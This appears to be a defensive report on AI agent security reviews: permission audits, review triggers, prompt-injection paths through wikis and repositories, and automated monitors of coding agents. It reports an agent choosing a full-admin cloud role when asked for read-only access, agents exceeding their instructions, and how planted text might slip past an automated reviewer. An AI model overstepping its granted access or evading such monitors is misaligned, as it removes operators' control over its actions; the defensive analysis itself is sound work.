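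*AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends immediate alerts whenever an agent's permissions change, weekly follow-up on automated scan findings, and formal reviews at intervals that depend on the agent's risk. AWS considers it a mistake to review all agents at the same interval. An agent that only provides information needs fewer reviews than one with broad permissions or tools that change things, so the repository agent would need frequent reviews if it gained push rights.

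AWS wants people involved as well as software because a scan can find an unused permission but can't determine whether next month's work will need it. The scan also would not flag a dangerous permission that the agent uses every day. The alerts cover only permissions in Amazon's own access system, so if the company keeps its code with another host, a broader repository token would not trigger them.

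The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, says that safeguards "will need continuous reassessment through rigorous evaluation" but doesn't list what should trigger it. Its more practical suggestion is to test tools from outside a vetted directory in a sandbox before they touch real data. The brief also discusses granting a permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it afterwards. The repository agent would then receive push rights for each assigned issue, and the team would review the rule that grants them. The Forum warns that this approach fits poorly with recurring tasks, which are a main attraction of agents.

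NIST's own guidance on agents is at an earlier stage. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* aims to adapt SP 800-53, the catalog that contains CM-3 and CM-4, for AI. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents, but the only overlay outline available for download from NIST covers predictive AI. For now, an agency has to interpret requirements that NIST wrote for ordinary software.

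There is also no settled way to identify an agent, which affects what counts as a change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, existing login and access standards assume software that behaves predictably and acts for one authenticated person or machine. OpenAI proposes to identify an agent by a combination of things, including the software behind it, the running process, the task and the session. If a company's records identified agents this way and listed the model as part of the software, a new model would appear as a change of identity, and the company could require a new security review when that happened.

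### What the lists leave out

The table matches the examples in four of these documents to the five conditions of a security analysis, then to the model and the controls. It leaves out the Forum's brief, which has no list of examples.

| Condition | NIST's framework | FedRAMP | OpenAI's checklist | AWS's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task authority | New business functions | None | More autonomy | None |
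| Contributors | None | None | None | None |
| Tools | New applications, changed services | New third-party services | New tools | None |
| Credentials | Changed security controls | Token refreshes, as routine | New data access | Any changed permission |
| Consequences | New information about impact | A service moved to a higher security category | None | None |
| Model | Upgraded applications | Added models | None | None |
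| Controls | Changed security controls | Firewall rules, as routine | New execution environments | Changed permission limits |

Some of these matches depend on a broad reading of the rules. NIST wrote "upgraded application" with ordinary programs in mind, and the phrase may not cover a new version of a hosted model.

No list includes a change in who can write the content a system reads. This omission is understandable in the older rules, because a new author on a wiki could not make an ordinary search program behave differently. It is more surprising in OpenAI's guide, which warns repeatedly that content can steer an agent. The guide's "data access" item would cover connecting the repository agent to a second issue tracker, but not letting customers write in the first one. The guide does advise documenting what can influence an agent before increasing its reach, so a team would probably notice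 the customers' access at the next expansion, but that might be a year later.

The checklist also omits model changes. It covers only what the agent itself gains, so it would miss a new deployment job that starts from the repository agent's branches.

In principle, a broad test such as NIST's has none of these gaps. Opening the issue tracker affects the agent's security, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand. So does GitHub's new rule for clearing its cache, which made the kind of attack that threatened Cline easier.

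The person who applies the test often wants the change to go ahead. In OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page of comments on a draft of the framework, the reviewer Walter Houser wrote that NIST had previously left "significant change" undefined. He said many people had therefore concluded that no change was ever significant, largely to avoid a new authorization. He gave no figures, but the incentive he described is real.

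Houser also objected to the draft's list of examples. He thought the listed events were routine and that agencies might put off valuable upgrades to avoid a review. The same could happen with AI agents if every new model meant weeks of paperwork.

Software such as the nightly comparison can check for changes that are on a list, and an auditor can see months later whether a review followed. It is much harder for an auditor to show that an engineer was wrong to consider a change unimportant, although FedRAMP's requirement to record the reasoning and the approver's name helps.

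NIST's present framework combines a broad definition with examples, and a team could do the same for its agents if it adds the conditions missing from the existing lists. The repository agent's new push token would match a listed trigger on the first night. None of the four lists includes letting customers file issues, so under the existing rules a reviewer would see this change only if somebody recognized that a support decision had changed the agent's security.

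## Setting review triggers for the two example agents

A support manager who lets customers file issues is unlikely to warn the team behind the repository agent, so the team needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the manager. To write one, the team picks an assumption from the security analysis, finds a sign that it has failed, and decides how large a change should set off the trigger. The team then chooses a response, names the person who decides, and sets out what the agent may do in the meantime.

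### From an assumption to a trigger

D1–D7 and R1–R7 are a good starting list, but the cases exposed gaps. R5 rules out jobs with access to secrets that start from the agent's branches. The Cline case shows that it should also rule out jobs with access to secrets that load files the agent can alter. R6 should name the reasoning setting as well as the model version. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, its list also needs a line about what it may save.

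Many teams put off writing the list. In Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt useful work, so organizations plan to add limits once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes."

The sign for R5 is a new entry in the repository host's list of automated jobs, which a nightly comparison with the host's settings would detect.

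Signs that rely on a record of the agent's actions are less dependable. Zorz reports on a survey in which 84% of organizations claimed visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A headline from the survey was that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, but respondents had agreed only that AI now handles decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. An organization that lets an agent close routine alerts could truthfully say yes to that. Illumio published the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. Illumio has an interest in alarming results, but the gap between 84% and 49% is still informative because the same people answered both questions.

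Other evidence also suggests that agents' actions are hard to trace. A Cloud Security Alliance survey with 228 responses, which received funding from the vendor Aembit, reported that more than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent actions from human ones. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on whether someone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that search documents averaged 21.0. Wherever possible, a trigger should therefore depend on a setting, such as a token's scope or a list of editors, that a team can check even if it cannot trace what the agent did.

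Some assumptions can fail without any sign, such as a changed setting. For example, merge reviewers may get tired, attackers may get a better model, or a supplier may alter the software behind an unchanged tool definition. For these assumptions, the team can only schedule a new test in advance.

The threshold should depend on what a change makes possible, because a one-line edit can start a deployment. For R5, the threshold is one new job. Counts are more useful when a single event means little. For example, Claude Code's Auto mode stops and asks a person when its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The repository agent's team could treat refused pushes to the main branch the same way, since one may be a mistake but several in a row suggest that something is steering the agent.

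The trigger also needs an owner. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organizations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved an agent accountable for its results, and the security chief accountable for its limits. For R5, the engineering manager would decide whether automatic deployment is worth the risk, and the security team would control the agent's push rights in the meantime. Each owner needs a deputy so that the trigger still works when the owner is on holiday.

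Finally, the trigger sets what the agent can do until the review is done. When R5 fails, the agent can still read code and run tests, but it saves its fixes for a developer to push. This restriction should stay until the owner lifts it. If it expired after a week, the change would go through without a review whenever the owner was busy.

### Four responses

A trigger can lead to one of four responses:

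- Continue and log: the agent keeps working as before, and the team records the old setting, the new setting and the assumption affected.
- Narrow permissions automatically: software takes away something the agent was approved to do, without waiting for a person.
- Block only the new capability: the agent keeps everything it had, but cannot use the new tool, access or model version until the owner approves it.
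- Suspend the agent pending full review: the agent stops, the team revokes its credentials and tests that they no longer work, and someone re-examines the whole analysis.

Logging is enough when the worst result of the change is one the original approval already accepted. If the change adds something the team can hold back, blocking it is the least disruptive response, because the approved work continues. But a team often can't hold a change back. For example, the agent's owners don't run the build system, so they can't stop a new deployment job. They can still make the job harmless by removing the agent's right to push. Software may remove that right without asking, under the rule in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that authority may be reduced freely.

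Narrowing can still do damage if it interrupts the agent between two related pushes, so the software should let the agent finish any update it has already started. Suspension is for when the team no longer knows what the agent can do, or when a control that the other responses rely on has failed.

### A trigger table

The table below is an original proposal based on the experiments, cases and rules described above. Nobody has tested it as a standard, and a team with other tools or data should expect to change it.

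| Condition | What sets off the trigger | Documentation agent | Repository agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task authority | Its instructions give it a new kind of task | Continue and log, if it still only answers employees' questions | Block the new task |
| Contributors | Someone outside the company can write text that it reads | Continue and log if an employee reviews the text; otherwise narrow the search to reviewed pages | Narrow: it stops reading outsiders' text, or loses push rights if the host cannot filter by author |
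| Tools | A tool is new, or its definition has changed | Block that tool | Block that tool |
| Credentials | A token's scope differs from the approved one | Continue and log if it adds only pages that every employee may see; otherwise block the added access | Block the added access; suspend if anyone has used it without an approved task |
| Consequences | Another program starts acting on its output | Block the program's access to the answers | Narrow: it loses push rights |
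| Model | The version or the reasoning setting changes | Continue and log, with a short test within a week | Block the new version until it passes tests |
| Controls | An enforced limit weakens or disappears | Block links and images if answers start to load them; suspend if the server starts accepting writes | Suspend |

A new model version calls for a different response for each agent because the agents have different abilities. The documentation agent might give worse answers, but it has no tools for doing anything else. The repository agent might use its push rights in a way nobody expected, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did with Slack. The repository agent's team can keep the old version running while they test the new one with simulated attacks. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence, although a better attacker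 might succeed more often. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the team cannot block the new one and should remove the agent's push rights instead.

A changed tool definition gets the same response for both agents, but waiting for approval disrupts the documentation agent more. That agent is almost useless if it can't open pages, so its owner should promise a decision within a working day. The repository agent can often do other work while a test tool waits for approval.

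The table's thresholds would be too loose for some documentation agents. If employees ask how to restore a database and paste the answer into a terminal, a wrong answer can do as much harm as a bad push. In that case, the team could use the responses listed for the repository agent in the contributors and model rows.

### The documentation opens to outside editors

Suppose the company gives 30 contractors permission to edit the documentation. The wiki's administrator considers this routine staffing and tells nobody. That night, software compares the list of editors with the employee directory and finds 30 accounts that don't match. D2 has failed, so the contributors trigger goes off.

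The administrator has also let contractors publish without a second person's approval, so the response is to narrow what the agent can read. The search tool excludes every page version that a contractor wrote and uses the last version an employee reviewed. Employees lose a few recent updates but can otherwise use the agent as usual. This works only if the wiki records who wrote and approved each version. Without that record, the search tool would have to exclude every page edited since the contractors arrived.

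The agent's owner must now decide whether to readmit contractors' text. The agent still holds no secrets and can't change anything, so the review can be short. The owner could readmit most contractors' pages once an employee has reviewed them, but let only employees write the pages about payments and system commands, where a false instruction would do the most harm. Reviewers should read the text that the search tool passes to the model, because the page as displayed may hide part of it. D2 would then record that employees and contractors can edit, and the nightly check would compare editors with the lists of both groups.

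The same change could also require action on the repository agent. If that agent reads the wiki, or asks the documentation agent how to configure its tests, contractors can now influence an agent with push rights. Its contributors trigger should cover changes to the wiki's list of editors as well as the repository's member list. When that trigger goes off, the repository agent stops consulting the documentation until its team has reviewed how wiki edits can reach it. An owner who considered only the documentation agent would have stopped after the half-hour review and missed the risk to the repository.

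### A token for one repository becomes a token for all of them

One of the repository agent's tasks fails at 4 p.m. because it needs a file from another repository. An engineer replaces the agent's token with one that covers every repository in the organization, and the task succeeds. At 2 a.m., the nightly check compares the token's scope with R4 and finds the difference.

The security team blocks only the added access. It issues and installs a token limited to the original repository, then revokes the broader token and tests that it no longer works. The agent can continue its other tasks, while the task that needs the second repository waits.

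The team also has to find out what happened during those ten hours. If the host's records show that the token opened only the one extra file, they support the engineer's account. If they show a push to an unrelated repository, the team should suspend the agent and treat the token as stolen. A company whose records don't link each action to a token has to treat every repository as exposed, which is much more work. An immediate alert of the kind AWS recommends would have cut the ten hours to minutes.

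Few companies would catch the problem when the agent first used the token elsewhere. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders and found that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to the minimum access they needed, and only 34% checked authorization when an agent tried a specific action. The figures were published in *New Cequence & EMA Research* by Cequence Security, which sells products to fix the problem. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap in a survey by another vendor, Delinea. In that survey, 99.7% of leaders said they had a formal policy on what data AI may reach, but only about 51% said that software checks access against that policy in real time.

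An agent can cause the same kind of change itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but the automated check stopped it. A credentials trigger therefore has to compare the old and new scopes, whoever made the change.

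When the engineer explains the failed task, the owner may find that the task needs only read access to one more repository for one afternoon. Even then, if the second repository is more confidential than the first, the agent could copy its contents to a branch that more people can read. The owner might approve the access for that task and have the developer who assigned the task check the branch before anyone else can see it.

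### Small changes that complete a path

The triggers handle both events because each includes one change that is plainly too large. A harder case starts in March, when an employee sets the wiki to import a supplier's release notes. Another employee approves the import rule, so the change counts as reviewed text for the documentation agent, and the team logs it. The repository agent does not use the wiki at this point.

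In June an engineer adds a job that copies wiki pages into a folder in the repository so developers can read them offline. The job writes under an internal account that belongs to the repository's members. No outsider has joined, so the repository agent's contributors trigger does not go off. In August the team tells the agent to read that folder before it runs tests. This improves how the agent does the same task, so the team logs this change too.

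The supplier can now put text in front of an agent that pushes to a remote branch:

supplier's release notes → wiki → repository folder → repository agent → remote branch

Nobody made a careless decision. The March change was harmless while nothing copied the wiki into the repository, and the June change would have been harmless if only employees had written the wiki. The triggers checked the approved configuration with each of the three changes separately, but the agent runs with all three, and nobody examined that combination. The formal models leave this problem, compositional drift, unsolved.

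Lower thresholds would not solve the problem. The team would have to review every import, copying job and edited instruction to catch the path by looking at one change at a time. Even then, a reviewer looking at the June job would need to know what changed in March. The team also could not examine every possible combination of changes, because 20 logged changes produce 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

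Fortunately, the company runs only the present combination. A check of the whole configuration can treat it as a map whose points are the agents, the places that hold text, and the systems that an agent can change. An arrow runs from one point to another if text or an action can pass that way. Software follows the arrows from every place where outsiders can write and checks whether any path reaches a remote write. It repeats the search after every logged change, however small.

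In this example, the search would find the path in June, two months before anyone told the agent to use the folder. The agent could already read every file in the repository, so it could read the supplier's text as soon as the job copied it. The August instruction only made the agent likely to do so. The team can break the path wherever that is easiest, for instance by copying only pages that an employee wrote. Until then, the agent can ignore the folder.

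On its first run, the search will also report the approved dependencies, since outsiders wrote those too and R2 lets the agent read them. The team has to decide whether merge review and the limits on the token make that path acceptable, and record why. Later searches can then report only new paths, instead of repeating the same warning every night until people stop reading it.

Dutta and Moharir's record of an agent could supply many of the arrows, but their software does not search for paths, so a team would have to add the search.

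The map will also be incomplete. An employee may paste a customer's email into an issue every morning, or two jobs may share a cache that nobody thought of as a place for text. Software cannot trace paths that are missing from the map, so the team also needs a periodic review. In that review, someone from outside the team could ask the people who use the wiki or run the build system where a sentence written by a stranger could end up. This is more likely to uncover missing paths than rereading the old analysis.

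AWS argues for combining automated checks with human reviews, because automated checks alone produce findings that nobody acts on, and people alone look too seldom. It also considers relying only on annual reviews a mistake. A reasonable starting point is a review every three months for the repository agent and every six months for the documentation agent. If a missed change is equally likely to happen on any day, the next review will come about six weeks later on average for the repository agent and three months later for the documentation agent.

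The periodic review should begin with a list of all agents, including those nobody uses, because a trigger based on changes will never go off for an agent that everyone has forgotten. According to Cequence Security, companies in the EMA survey had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of those still had working credentials.

### The cost of asking too often

Suppose a company has 40 agents like the repository agent, each agent sets off two triggers a month, and every review takes two hours. Reviews then take 160 hours a month, about one full-time job. If four fifths of the triggers lead only to a log entry that someone reads in five minutes, the total falls to about 37 hours. The attention saved may matter more than the time, because people who get too many requests stop looking at them.

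The best data on this come from coding tools, where users approve individual commands. Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it earlier put the figure at 93%. The approval rate alone can't show that human approval fails as a safety control, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* nonetheless takes the earlier figure as an admission that human approval does not work.

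The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real developers, but that would not easily explain the decline within a session. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality or taste, but people clearly engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

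Users who see too many prompts also find ways to remove them. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that reviews every small change to its agents should expect engineers to avoid the reviews in similar ways, such as by logging a new token as a refresh of an old one.

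Experience has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder summarized the same data more sceptically, as users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. The reasons for interrupting support the sceptical reading. The most common were supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and stopping work that was slow or excessive (17%), and none of the five listed reasons was about security.

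An alternative is to let software approve routine actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, while the testers caught 13.6%. A tired person is a poor backup for this software, because the testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

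But the automated reviewer is itself a Claude model, and it can share the agent's weaknesses. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer let through 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. An overeager agent makes the same mistake, so the reviewer is least reliable at judging task authority.

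Shared weakness is less of a worry with planted instructions, because the reviewer gets the user's messages and the proposed action but not the web pages and files the agent reads, or the agent's explanations. An attacker can't address the reviewer directly and has to get the agent to propose something that looks as if the user wanted it. In an outside test, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. This is weak evidence about the reviewer itself, because the attackers had prepared their attacks on a different model and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer.

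For single commands, then, the case against constant human approval is stronger, at least where the alternative is a person clicking through dozens of prompts. But that doesn't mean a model should decide whether to reopen a security policy. Most triggers in the table need no model, because ordinary software can compare a token's scope or a list of editors exactly, and planted text can't change the result. The remaining decisions are few and important, and people seem to examine such decisions properly. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

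Replacing a human approver with an automated one is also a change of controls, and a supplier can make that change for a team. On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. If a team on one of those plans had written in its security analysis that a developer approves every command, and nobody had chosen a setting, the analysis became out of date that day.
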